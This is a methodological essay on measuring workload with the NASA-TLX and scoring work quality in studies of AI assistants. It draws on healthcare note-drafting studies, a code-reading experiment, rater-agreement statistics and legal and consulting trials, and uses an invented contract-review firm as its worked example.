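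Some researchers reverse the performance item so that a high rating means success. *TreeReader* (2025), a test of a language-model tool for reading academic papers, used a version like this. Researchers then have to subtract the rating from the top of the scale before averaging, which turns a 70 back into a 30, as Yu and colleagues did on their own shorter scale. The reversed item is probably easier for participants, but it departs from the standard form, and forgetting the subtraction would make every score wrong. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced the item with one on how demanding it was to monitor one's performance. Because this is a different question, scores that include it are not comparable with ordinary ones.

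The firm keeps the standard performance item and has reviewers practise using it. Each reviewer fills in the questionnaire after the warm-up contract, and the researcher asks her to explain what her performance mark means. If she has misread the scale, he can explain it before any rating counts.

### Giving the questionnaire

People should fill in the NASA-TLX as soon as they finish a task. Hart and Staveland note that each moment of an experience replaces the last one in memory, so later ratings depend on what the person still remembers.

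The previous task can influence a rating even when people answer promptly. Hart lists this as a known problem and also notes that people adjust how they use the scale to the tasks in a study. Babaei and colleagues tested the first effect by giving people an easy or a hard memory exercise before a typing task. The average rating of the typing task was 49.9 after the easy exercise and 50.6 after the hard one, which is practically no difference. Participants had clear instructions to rate only the typing, which may have helped prevent an effect. Hart and Staveland recommend showing people beforehand what an easy and a difficult task look like. The firm's warm-up contract can partly serve this purpose if it contains one simple problem and one hard one.

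The wording, scale and medium have to be the same in both conditions. NASA offers the questionnaire on paper and as an app. When Hart and Staveland had people rate the same tasks in different ways, ratings on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings on paper, though differences between tasks followed much the same pattern in both. A firm could therefore use either, but if it collected baseline ratings on paper and ratings of assisted work on screen, it might see a 7-point increase that the assistant didn't cause.

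Many researchers use a seven-point scale. Subtracting 1, dividing by 6 and multiplying by 100 converts a 1–7 rating to a 0–100 score. The midpoint, 4, then becomes 50, whereas dividing by 7 and multiplying by 100 would give 57. Converted scores may still differ from scores collected on a 0–100 scale, since Taylor found that the response format and the rounding of answers both changed how the ratings were distributed.

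Yu and colleagues left out the physical demand item for people who sit at a desk. Doing the same would raise the invented reviewer's raw TLX from 45 to 52 (260 ÷ 5). Researchers who drop the item in both conditions can still compare those conditions with each other, but not with other studies. The firm keeps the item because it takes only a few seconds to ask.

Readers need to know all of this to interpret a score, but researchers often leave it out. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Only 14 stated that they used the raw TLX, and two that they used weights. Five said how people answered, such as on paper or on a computer. *Just Like This* is a good model. It states that it used the raw version with all six items, on sliders from 0 to 100 in steps of five. It also gives the direction of each slider, with performance running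 from "perfect" to "failed". The researchers added a question about tired arms and kept it out of the TLX score.

### Deciding which work people rate

When reviewers use an assistant, "the task" they rate is more ambiguous than it usually was for Hart and Staveland's pilots. A reviewer might think of reading the contract, questioning the assistant or checking its answers. If one reviewer includes the checking and another does not, they are rating different work.

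The firm should have her rate the same work that it timed. The instruction at the top of the questionnaire could read: "Rate the whole review, from opening the contract to saying you had finished. Include writing requests, waiting for answers, checking them and correcting mistakes." The wording can stay the same in the baseline condition, where "requests" and "answers" would refer to the search tool. Babaei and colleagues similarly reminded people in each questionnaire which of two tasks to rate.

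Workload rises and falls during a review, so a single rating of the whole review is hard to interpret. The rating seems to reflect some mixture of the worst moment, the average and the total, but nobody knows how much each contributes. A reviewer who had forty easy minutes and ten very hard ones checking a doubtful answer could reasonably mark mental demand at 30 or at 80. If the firm wants to know how demanding the checking was, it can add a question about it after the six items and report the answers separately.

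### Interpreting a score

The invented reviewer's score of 45 is close to average. Hertzum (2021) collected NASA-TLX values from 556 papers and found them spread evenly around a mean of 42. Grier (2015) gathered 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from 6.2 to 88.5. According to Babaei and colleagues' summary, both reviews found that typical values depend on the kind of work. Both collections probably mix raw and weighted scores, since many papers do not state which they used.

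Figures from a single field are more useful. Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* pooled 87 healthcare studies. In real-life settings, the mean TLX score was 49 overall, 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians. A hospital could use these figures to see whether its nurses' score is unusual, but not to decide whether they have too much to do, because the average nurse in these studies may already have been overloaded.

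There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were a long way from a threshold that would apply across tasks, and later reviews offer averages and ranges instead. If a supplier promises to keep staff workload "below 60", the firm should ask what that number is based on.

Percentage comparisons are also misleading because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, just as 80 degrees Fahrenheit is not a third hotter than 60. Grier found two groups of people who had done nothing but wait, and their average scores were 12.0 and 14.8.

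Equal differences in score may also reflect unequal differences in workload. Babaei and colleagues cite Estes (2015), who found that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases. On such a curve, a ten-point change in rating reflects a larger change in workload near either end than in the middle. A fall from 60 to 45 can therefore be described as 15 points lower, but not as 25% less workload.

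### The dispute over what the index measures

Hart defends the index on the basis of her review of 550 studies, which concluded that it had proved reasonably easy to use and reliably sensitive to changes that mattered in experiments. Critics often point out that the six items correlate with each other. Hart argues that this is expected if they all measure aspects of the same thing.

She acknowledges that when scores in the surveyed studies did not differ between two versions of a task, it was almost impossible to tell whether the index had missed a real difference or there was none. She chose the studies for breadth rather than at random, and published studies may over-represent successes.

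Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, tested which calculations the ratings can support and concluded that both the weighted and raw total scores are meaningless. For groups, researchers can usually treat an item's ratings as an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal changes. For one person, the ratings give only an order, so a reviewer who marks 70 and then 50 found the second task less demanding, but the ratings don't show by how much. Bolton and colleagues recommend analysing each item separately.

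Combining items is a problem because it requires an assumption about how much each one contributes to workload. Suppose an assistant lowers reviewers' mental demand by 20 points, raises their frustration by 15 and changes nothing else. The raw TLX falls by 0.8 points, which suggests slightly less workload, but only if a point of frustration adds as much to workload as a point of mental demand. If it adds twice as much, workload has gone up, and the questionnaire provides no way to tell which weighting is right.

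However, other critics object to analysing the items separately. Babaei and colleagues argue that Hart and Staveland chose the items because they correlated with workload, so a single item cannot represent overall workload. Of the 75 papers they reviewed, 20 compared items without calculating a total, and two used mental demand alone. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo add that researchers who test items individually need to correct for multiple testing.

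The best response to the objection about weights is to report the total and all six items together. If no item rises, the total cannot rise, whatever the weights. If some items rise while others fall, the firm should describe those changes rather than rely on the total.

A more basic disagreement is over whether workload exists for the index to measure. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, discuss evidence that ratings often do not agree with bodily measures or with performance, which is hard to explain if all of them reflect one underlying state. De Winter, in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014), proposes an operational view, in which a workload score is valuable for what it helps to predict and does not describe something real in a person's head.

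De Winter found no sign that researchers had gradually improved the index. He attributes its dominance to a "Matthew effect", in which a popular method becomes more popular because people already use it. Babaei and colleagues found the same dominance at CHI, where only two of 270 papers that measured workload used anything else.

### The test with a one-key keyboard

Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to provide strong evidence against the index. They recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 98. The software highlighted groups of letters in turn, and participants typed by pressing a single key when the right group lit up. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one, and each participant used only one version.

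People in the hard version averaged 11.8 highlighting steps per letter, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. Yet their mean raw TLX was 48, slightly below the 52 in the easy version, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the index may not be sensitive enough for such studies.

They mention low power as one possible explanation. But if the two groups were about the same size, the published averages and standard deviations give an interval for the hard version from roughly 11 points lower to 3 points higher, so a large increase in rated workload is unlikely.

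A better explanation may be that the hard version was not much harder. It took more steps, but each step took half as long. By the paper's formula for typing speed, the average step counts correspond to about 2.1 words per minute in the easy version and 2.0 in the hard one. People who type at nearly the same speed might well report a similar workload. Babaei and colleagues consider a weak difference in difficulty unlikely because earlier work found more errors at short intervals, but the step counts alone do not rule it out.

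The design also made it difficult to measure workload with the index. Each participant tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge. The twelve invented reviewers will each have worked in both conditions.

Two other results from the experiment are harder to dismiss. The raw TLX had a correlation of only 0.23 with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, a newer 17-item measure of workload. This may be partly because some of the questionnaire's items, such as recognising faces, have little to do with typing. The raw TLX also had a correlation of −0.23 with typing speed. People who reported more workload tended to type more slowly, but the link was too weak to predict anyone's speed.

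This weak prediction matters a great deal on De Winter's view, but it would trouble Hart less. She argues that people can perform well under heavy strain, and that designers need workload ratings because performance does not reveal that strain. If so, the ratings should predict something else, such as whether reviewers keep using an assistant after the study. The firm could check this in its software logs a few months later.

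### What the firm can still use it for

Despite these criticisms, the firm can still ask whether the same reviewers found contract review more or less demanding with the assistant. Each reviewer rates both conditions, so her personal idea of workload affects both scores. The firm can report the average change in raw TLX in points, with a confidence interval, alongside the change in each item.

Babaei and colleagues advise against statistical tests that assume equal distances between ratings, and suggest alternatives such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. That test still ranks the sizes of people's changes, so it does not avoid the assumption completely. A simpler check is to count how many of the twelve reviewers gave a lower score with the assistant. If ten did, the direction of the result hardly depends on the distances between ratings, but if only six did, a lower average may come from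 one or two people who used the ends of the scale.

The firm should not use the scores to rank its reviewers or to decide who is overloaded, because a senior reviewer's 60 and a trainee's 50 may reflect different ideas of what counts as hard work. The scores also don't measure how well anyone reviewed a contract. One of the six items covers performance, but it records only the reviewer's own opinion.

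## What workload ratings show about assistants, and what they miss

The richest evidence on workload comes from healthcare. Much of it concerns assistants that record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 professionals in seven countries. Thirteen of the studies tested note-drafting assistants. Clinicians generally reported lower workload with them, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

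### Estimates from two studies

The studies used different rating scales, so Gong and colleagues converted the changes into standard deviations before combining them. They had only two studies for each outcome in the table.

| Outcome | Combined change (standard deviations) | Conventional interval | Interval the review uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal demand | −1.46 | −1.67 to −1.25 | −2.81 to −0.11 |
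| Effort | −1.29 | −1.42 to −1.16 | −2.16 to −0.42 |
| Mental demand | −1.29 | −1.65 to −0.93 | −3.64 to 1.07 |
| Documentation time | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.11 | −1.10 to 0.61 |

The wider intervals allow for differences in an assistant's effect between workplaces. Two studies give very little information about how much the effect varies, so the calculation multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, which makes each interval about 6.5 times as wide.

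Temporal demand and effort clearly fell, while mental demand and documentation time showed no clear change. Mental demand may still have fallen, because both studies found a reduction and the estimate is the same as for effort. The size of the reduction varied more between the studies than it did for effort, which widened the interval until it included zero. For documentation time, the estimated change is itself small.

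All three workload estimates come from the same two studies, and their wide intervals do not account for flaws that the studies share. Both studies tested the product Abridge, mainly on early adopters and without a comparison group. The larger one, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025), analysed ratings from 263 clinicians in six US health systems before and after 30 days with the assistant. On a 10-point scale, average effort fell from 7.3 to 4.7 and mental demand from 6.8 to 4.4.

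Several features of the study probably made these results look better. The clinicians volunteered, and 179 of the 451 who took part did not complete both surveys. The answers were not anonymous, and the supplier sent out the survey in five of the six health systems. The follow-up questions began with "With Abridge", which reminded people what they were judging. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiasts may have been more likely to join, and that some clinicians may have answered favourably to please their managers.

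Clinicians rated how demanding it was to write notes. A clinician who now spends her time correcting drafts may not think of that as writing, so she may leave it out of her rating.

A low response rate can distort workload ratings even more. For *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) sent a three-item version of the NASA-TLX to 329 emergency clinicians. Only 25 answered before the assistant was introduced and 15 afterwards, and they were mostly different people. The average score was 40 points lower in the second survey, with an interval from 30 to 50. But all 15 later respondents used the assistant. If clinicians who disliked it ignored the survey, the average could have fallen sharply without anyone's workload changing much, and the interval does not account for this.

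The software logs show a smaller change. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the assistant. Among 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with it and some without, the typical difference in editing time was 0.17 minutes (interval from 1 minute less to 1.55 minutes more with the assistant). Editing time for conventional notes excludes the initial writing or dictation, so the assistant may still have saved time overall.

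### The 10-point threshold

Gong and colleagues describe reductions of 24 to 40 points as clinically meaningful because they exceed a "minimally important difference" of 10 points, for which they cite Hart and Staveland's 1988 paper. That paper describes how Hart and Staveland built the index. They did not ask clinicians what size of change matters to them, so the paper can't justify a threshold of clinical importance. The 10-point threshold is also not far above the 7-point difference they found between answers on paper and on a computer. The invented firm should not use it to decide whether its assistant is worth having.

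The range of 24 to 40 points also mixes different scales. The 24-point change is on a 0–100 scale, but the 40-point reduction seems to come from a trial that used a four-item scale, which researchers usually score from 0 to 400 by adding the items. That reduction would be about 10 points on a 0–100 scale.

### A randomised trial of note-drafting assistants

That trial, by Lukac and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, provides some of the best evidence in the review. As Gong and colleagues describe it, the researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use DAX Copilot, to use a competing assistant called Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Physicians rated their workload on four items adapted from the NASA-TLX, which omitted frustration and performance. Documentation times came from the medical record system.

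| Assistant | Workload compared with usual practice | Documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | 39.9 points lower | No significant change |
| Nabla | 31.7 points lower | 9.5% less |

DAX Copilot had the larger reduction in workload ratings but no clear effect on time. It may have made the work less demanding without shortening it, for example by sparing physicians the effort of remembering a conversation. Physicians may also have given lower workload ratings because they expected the assistant to help.

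The trial can't separate these explanations because the physicians knew whether they had an assistant. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide who gets the treatment, but a physician can see whether a draft note has appeared. Physicians who got an assistant may have understated their workload, and those who had hoped for one but didn't get it may have overstated theirs. Random assignment does not prevent either reaction.

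Gong and colleagues nevertheless rate the trial's measurements as having a low risk of bias, partly because it used validated questionnaires. They are stricter about a trial by Afshar and colleagues (2025) at the University of Wisconsin because its participants reported on themselves and knew when they had the assistant. This objection applies to the questionnaires in both trials. It matters less for times taken from software logs, although physicians could still work differently because they know they are in a trial.

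The Wisconsin trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the assistant but start dates are assigned at random. This could suit an employer whose staff refuse to go without one. Over 24 weeks, 66 practitioners reported less exhaustion and disengagement when using Abridge, by an average of 0.44 points (interval 0.25 to 0.62). This score measures burnout, which can change for reasons other than the workload of writing notes.

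Comparing two assistants also reduces the problem of expectations, because all participants know they have AI. However, it doesn't show how working with either assistant compares with unaided work.

### From producing to verifying

Two other tools in the review had worse results, though neither is a language-model assistant. One predicts which children in an emergency department may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. Average workload was 43 before its introduction and 57 afterwards. The other marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. Radiologists reported no significant change in workload with it, but their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes.

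Gong and colleagues suggest that such tools add verification load, the effort of checking what an AI system has produced. This is plausible, but none of the 21 studies measured it directly. The sepsis alerts could also have raised workload just by interrupting people, since an alert adds a task, while a draft note replaces writing the clinician would have done anyway. Decision support doesn't always raise workload. In a simulation, clinicians rated their workload at 57.1 with software that guided large blood transfusions and 64.5 with a paper protocol.

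A language-model assistant can create verification load even when it saves time. The invented reviewer 1 took 60 minutes with the search tool and 45 with the assistant. Suppose she could rate her effort separately for each part of the work:

| Part of the review | Search tool | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 50 minutes, effort 50 | 25 minutes, effort 30 |
| Checking | 10 minutes, effort 40 | 20 minutes, effort 70 |
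| Average, weighted by time | 48.3 | 47.8 |

If her single rating after each review reflected this average, the firm would see no change in effort, even though checking now takes twice as long and is the hardest part of the job. The firm might then give her more contracts per day, and so more checking, without knowing how tiring it is.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that predicts patients' risks and uses a language model to write a recommendation. Sixteen clinicians assessed five cases with the system and five without, and rated their workload after each set. They reported a lower workload with the system, but their accuracy was similar with and without it.

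The researchers had usable screen recordings for 12 of the clinicians, who averaged 118 seconds per case with the system and 113 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference. The researchers also counted how often each person paged through the list of risk factors, pointed at values on the risk chart or moved between views. The nine senior clinicians did these things more than the three juniors and took slightly longer with the system than without it. The juniors took about 32% less time with it, but three people are too few to show that juniors generally save time.

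Zhu and colleagues interpret the seniors' behaviour as checking the AI's reasoning. Their interviews support this, though a person can also point at a chart out of curiosity. Counts of such behaviour help show where people look for evidence, but not how much effort judging that evidence takes.

### The code-reading study

Researchers can also measure load while people are working. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, the students could question Google's Gemini chatbot in a browser on a second monitor. They spent two and a half to six minutes reading each piece, then answered four questions about it without AI while the code stayed on screen.

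A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button worn on the thumb. This is a detection-response task, which researchers developed to study distracted driving. People tend to respond more slowly when the main task takes up more of their attention. After each quiz, the students filled in the NASA-TLX and a one-item rating of the task's difficulty.

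| Measure | Result with AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Response time, reading and quiz together | 11.2% slower |
| Response time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Response time during the quiz | 6.9% slower |
| NASA-TLX | No detected change (p = 0.18) |
| One-item difficulty rating | No detected change (p = 0.16) |
| Average quiz score out of 4 | 3.22 with AI, 3.23 without |

Students responded more slowly with AI at all three code lengths, by 8.9% for short pieces, 15.2% for medium ones and 9.5% for long ones. The gap was larger for medium pieces because students responded faster than usual to them without AI.

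White and colleagues conclude that AI increased the students' workload without their noticing. The slower responses are good evidence that something changed, but the ratings are weaker evidence that nobody noticed. The study recorded 8,048 button presses but only 120 completed NASA-TLX questionnaires, so a change would be harder to detect in the ratings. A p-value of 0.18 does not show that workload felt the same in both conditions, or that AI made the work feel easier, as the paper's title implies. The students also rated each task after a quiz taken without AI, and they may have remembered the quiz best.

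The statistical model probably makes the response-time result look more certain than it is, because it allowed students to differ in their usual speed but not in how much AI slowed them down. If AI slowed some students much more than others, the thousands of presses cannot make up for having only 20 students.

Students with AI may have responded more slowly to the vibrations because they had to move between two screens, read the replies and decide what to ask, even if the code itself was no harder to understand. White and colleagues excluded responses made while students were typing, but these were only 2.6% of the total, and students were still dividing their attention when they read a reply or looked back at the code. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant built into the code editor might have a different effect.

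Switching screens can't directly explain the slower responses during the quiz, when students no longer had the chatbot. White and colleagues suggest that students who had used AI understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. About a quarter of the students let the AI's explanations replace reading the code. They may have had more of it left to read during the quiz, in which case using AI only postponed some of the work. Greater effort can also be a sign of useful engagement. The quiz scores don't show which explanation is right, because students answered all four questions correctly in about half of the tasks, even without AI.

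This way of using a chatbot probably took up more attention, at least partly because of the second screen, and some of that extra demand probably continued after the chatbot was gone. Nobody knows how response time corresponds to workload, so an 11.2% slower response does not mean 11.2% more workload. To find out how much the second screen contributed, researchers could add a condition in which it shows a written explanation of the code instead of a chatbot. If responses were just as slow, the chatbot itself would not be the cause.

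### Delays that people noticed

Workload ratings also don't always reflect differences that people notice. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 240 people who did three short writing or advice tasks online with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply to begin. About a quarter of the people with 2-second waits noticed a delay, compared with about four fifths of those with 20-second waits. None of the six NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly between the three groups.

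The questionnaire may still have been accurate. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its effect, 45% said it made little or no difference, and only 7% mentioned frustration or similar feelings. Longer waits also made the replies seem more thoughtful.

The waits also made up a small part of the session, which typically took 25 minutes. People sent about five or six new requests over the three tasks, so those with 20-second waits spent roughly 90 to 110 seconds longer waiting than those with 2-second waits. People rated their workload only once, at the end, and had no other delay to compare theirs with.

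In the code-reading study, the response task gave separate evidence that attention was under more strain. Tan and colleagues had no such measure, so their finding may simply mean that short delays added little workload. To test whether a slow assistant makes contract review more demanding, the firm should have each reviewer work with both a slow and a fast assistant and fill in the questionnaire after each.

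### When to add another measure

A detection-response task is worth adding when researchers want to know when workload rises during a short task. It suits reading better than writing, because typing gets in the way of pressing the button. Researchers need the device, a practice session for each participant and someone to mark when participants type. The detection-response task also adds work. At one vibration every four seconds, a reviewer would press the button 900 times an hour, which few people would accept in their normal job.

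Physiological measures do not require participants to respond, but they need more equipment and lose more data. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, 20 people did four kinds of task with and without Microsoft's Copilot in Word. They wore a headband that used light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and a wristband that recorded heart rate and sweating. The researchers lost six people's data from each device because of noisy signals, connection faults, errors in marking the recordings and refusals to wear the device.

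The participants reported lower workload with Copilot on three of the four tasks, but the wristband and headband detected no change. The participants' ratings may still have been accurate, because the wristband also detected no differences between reading comprehension, event planning, poetry and personal reflection, and so may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of Copilot. The headband did detect more activity during personal reflection than during reading comprehension or planning. Physiological measures therefore make sense mainly for laboratories with a specific question about the body or brain, and those laboratories should recruit enough people to allow for losses of this size.

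One-item scales are much quicker to answer. Examples include the difficulty rating in the code-reading study and the Paas scale, on which participants rate how much mental effort a task took. A single item does not distinguish time pressure from frustration, and if researchers ask it only at the end, it has the same weakness as the NASA-TLX. However, they can also ask it repeatedly during the work, although each question interrupts the participant and frequent ones may lead to careless answers.

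For the invented firm, it would be enough to ask the reviewer every 15 minutes, "How hard are you working right now, from 0 to 100?" The firm should ask this in both conditions and pause the task timer while she answers. The screen recording would show whether she was reading the contract, writing a request or checking a reply, so the firm could see whether effort is highest during checking. She would still complete the full NASA-TLX at the end.

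## Scoring the quality of the finished work

The invented reviewers saved an average of 8.9 minutes per contract with the assistant, but they also missed more of the planted problems. On average, they found 17 of the 20 problem clauses with the search tool and 15 with the assistant. Suppose each missed clause later costs the firm 10 minutes:

| Average per contract | Search tool | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
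| Review time | 61.7 minutes | 52.8 minutes |
| Clauses missed | 3 | 5 |
| Later cost of missed clauses | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Total | 91.7 minutes | 102.8 minutes |

The saving becomes a loss of about 11 minutes. This result depends heavily on how long a missed clause takes to deal with, because the assistant would still save time overall if the average were below about 4.5 minutes (8.9 ÷ 2). The firm could estimate that average from records of past disputes and corrections, but the individual cases may be very unequal. If 99 of every 100 missed clauses never matter and the other takes a lawyer 17 hours to sort out, the average is still about 10 minutes.

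To find out how certain the loss is, the firm should calculate this total for each reviewer in each condition, then compare the reviewer's two totals. This keeps each person's speed paired with their accuracy.

### Which method suits which work

| Method | Suitable work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewing contracts, code or accounts | Covers only the kinds of error planted |
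| Answer key | Diagnosis, calculation, data analysis | Needs a question with a known right answer |
| Expert rubric | Reports, letters, legal memos | Raters disagree, and good writing can sway them |
| Acceptance by a real reviewer | Code, articles, drafts for a senior colleague | Standards vary, and the reviewer may know who did the work |
| Later cost of repair | Work that other people build on | Slow and expensive to measure |

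Planted errors should resemble mistakes the firm has seen, and some should be hard to spot. Twenty errors in one contract is far more than usual and may make reviewers more alert than they would be at work. A lawyer has to check apparent false alarms before the scorer counts them, because some may be real problems that nobody planted.

Researchers can combine methods. For a memo about a contract, they could check the facts against an answer key and have experts rate the advice.

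### Rubrics and blinding

A rubric lists the criteria and describes what each score means. Researchers should write it before anyone sees the finished work, or they may end up rewarding whatever the assistant happens to do well. Accuracy and writing style need separate scores. For accuracy, a rubric for contract memos might give a memo 6 out of 7 if every statement about the contract is correct, 4 if there is one minor error, and 2 if an error would change the advice.

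Raters should not know which condition a document came from. Researchers can give documents random numbers, mix the conditions, and remove names and file histories. In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), law professors wrote and answered 40 contract-law questions of the kind students ask, then evaluated answers without knowing whether AI or another professor had written them. The AI systems performed about as well as the best human instructor. The study tested AI alone, so it does not show how well professors would answer with an assistant.

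Raters may recognize an assistant's work even when the author's name is hidden, because it may contain characteristic headings, bullet points or stock opening phrases. Researchers can put all documents into one plain format and delete leftover chat phrases, such as an offer of further help. They should not rewrite sentences, because the writing is part of what they are testing. After scoring, they can ask raters to guess which condition each document came from. If the guesses are much better than chance, the researchers should report that the blinding was weak.

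### Two raters and Cohen's kappa

At least two people should rate the documents, or a random sample of them, without discussing them first. Suppose two lawyers each pass or fail 50 memos:

| | Second lawyer passes | Second lawyer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer passes | 30 | 5 |
| First lawyer fails | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 40 of 50 memos, or 80%. But two people who pass most documents will often agree by luck. Each lawyer passed 35 memos (70%) and failed 15 (30%). If their decisions were unrelated, they would both pass 49% of the memos (0.7 × 0.7) and both fail 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

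kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Researchers often call a value like this "moderate", but the cut-offs for such labels are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If both lawyers had passed the same 40 memos and disagreed on the other ten, with each passing five that the other failed, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be −0.11. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of verdicts alongside kappa. For scores on a scale, they can use weighted kappa, which treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a four-point one.

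Disagreement between raters adds noise, which can hide a real difference between conditions. It can also bias the result if a strict rater scores more assisted than unassisted work, so each rater should score the same amount of work from each condition. High agreement does not prove that the scores are right, since two raters can miss the same mistake when it is well written.

### Two experiments from 2023

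In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated professionals to do two writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release or a short report. A random half were given access to ChatGPT for the second task. The comparison group took an average of 27 minutes on that task. Those offered ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher.

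Three experienced professionals from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing its condition. Two graders' scores for the same text correlated at only 0.44. The average of three grades is more reliable. By a standard formula, it would correlate at about 0.70 with the average from another three such graders (3 × 0.44 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.44)).

People can use an assistant to work faster, do better work, or both. To separate these effects, Noy and Zhang required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. Grades in this group rose by 0.33 standard deviations with ChatGPT, but this smaller gain could be due to chance. Graders also scored ChatGPT's unedited output. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher, so their editing apparently added nothing the graders could detect.

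The graders in Noy and Zhang's study did not check facts. The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and Noy and Zhang judged that open-ended research tasks would have cost too much to fact-check. Their result is therefore evidence about the quality of writing done with GPT-3.5, but it provides little evidence about work in which a wrong figure matters.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that scored both the correctness and the quality of work by 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with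 GPT-4 and a guide to writing prompts. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, from 1 to 10.

| Group | Correct answer | Coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting guide | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

A firm that measured only time and coherence would have chosen the group that was wrong most often. Even among the wrong answers, recommendations written with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence. GPT-4 may have misled some of the more capable consultants, which could explain part of this gap. Either way, a reader would have had little warning that these recommendations were wrong.

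Dell’Acqua and colleagues tested the task in advance to make sure that GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the fall in correct answers does not show how often AI harms consulting work. Today's models may well solve the task. Evaluations still need to score correctness separately from presentation, whatever the model.

The other consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 could do them well. Their average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 (30% higher) and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the guide (34% higher). The researchers then asked design students with experience in footwear to rate the creativity of the ideas from the first task, ignoring spelling and grammar. By that measure, the improvement was only 12% to 14%. The gap shows how much an effect can depend on the scoring, though it has no single explanation because the raters,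 the criterion and the number of tasks all differed.

### Ceiling effects

If most people get full marks in the baseline condition, the score cannot show an improvement. This ceiling effect would have affected the earlier task on which most documents received the maximum score. Scores can still fall, so a task that is too easy makes an assistant look worse than it is.

Baseline scores on the invented contracts were fairly close to the ceiling. Reviewers found 17 of the 20 planted problems in the baseline, so with the assistant they could find at most three more, but up to 17 fewer. Harder problems would leave more room for improvement. But the ceiling can't explain why the number found fell to 15.

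### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first blind-graded trial of AI assistance in legal work. The trial randomly assigned law students to do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that plans its answer before giving it, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. The trial, first reported in 2025, produced the 12% to 37% time savings described earlier. Each of 127 law students did six assignments, two without AI and two with each tool. Three groups of students rotated through the conditions in different orders, so every assignment had answers from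 all three conditions.

According to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors used detailed rubrics to score accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the grading as blind. Overall quality was the average of the five scores. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that overall quality rose on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent.

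Three of the five criteria (organisation, clarity and professionalism) concern presentation, so the average score can rise even when accuracy falls. If an assistant lowered accuracy by two points and raised each of those three by one point, the average would rise by 0.2. The measured gains came mainly from these three criteria. Evidence on accuracy was mixed, although o1-preview improved the depth of analysis on three assignments. LawNext also reports 11 hallucinations (invented facts or sources) in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent. These were rare across roughly 250 assignments per tool, but a single invented case can ruin a court filing.

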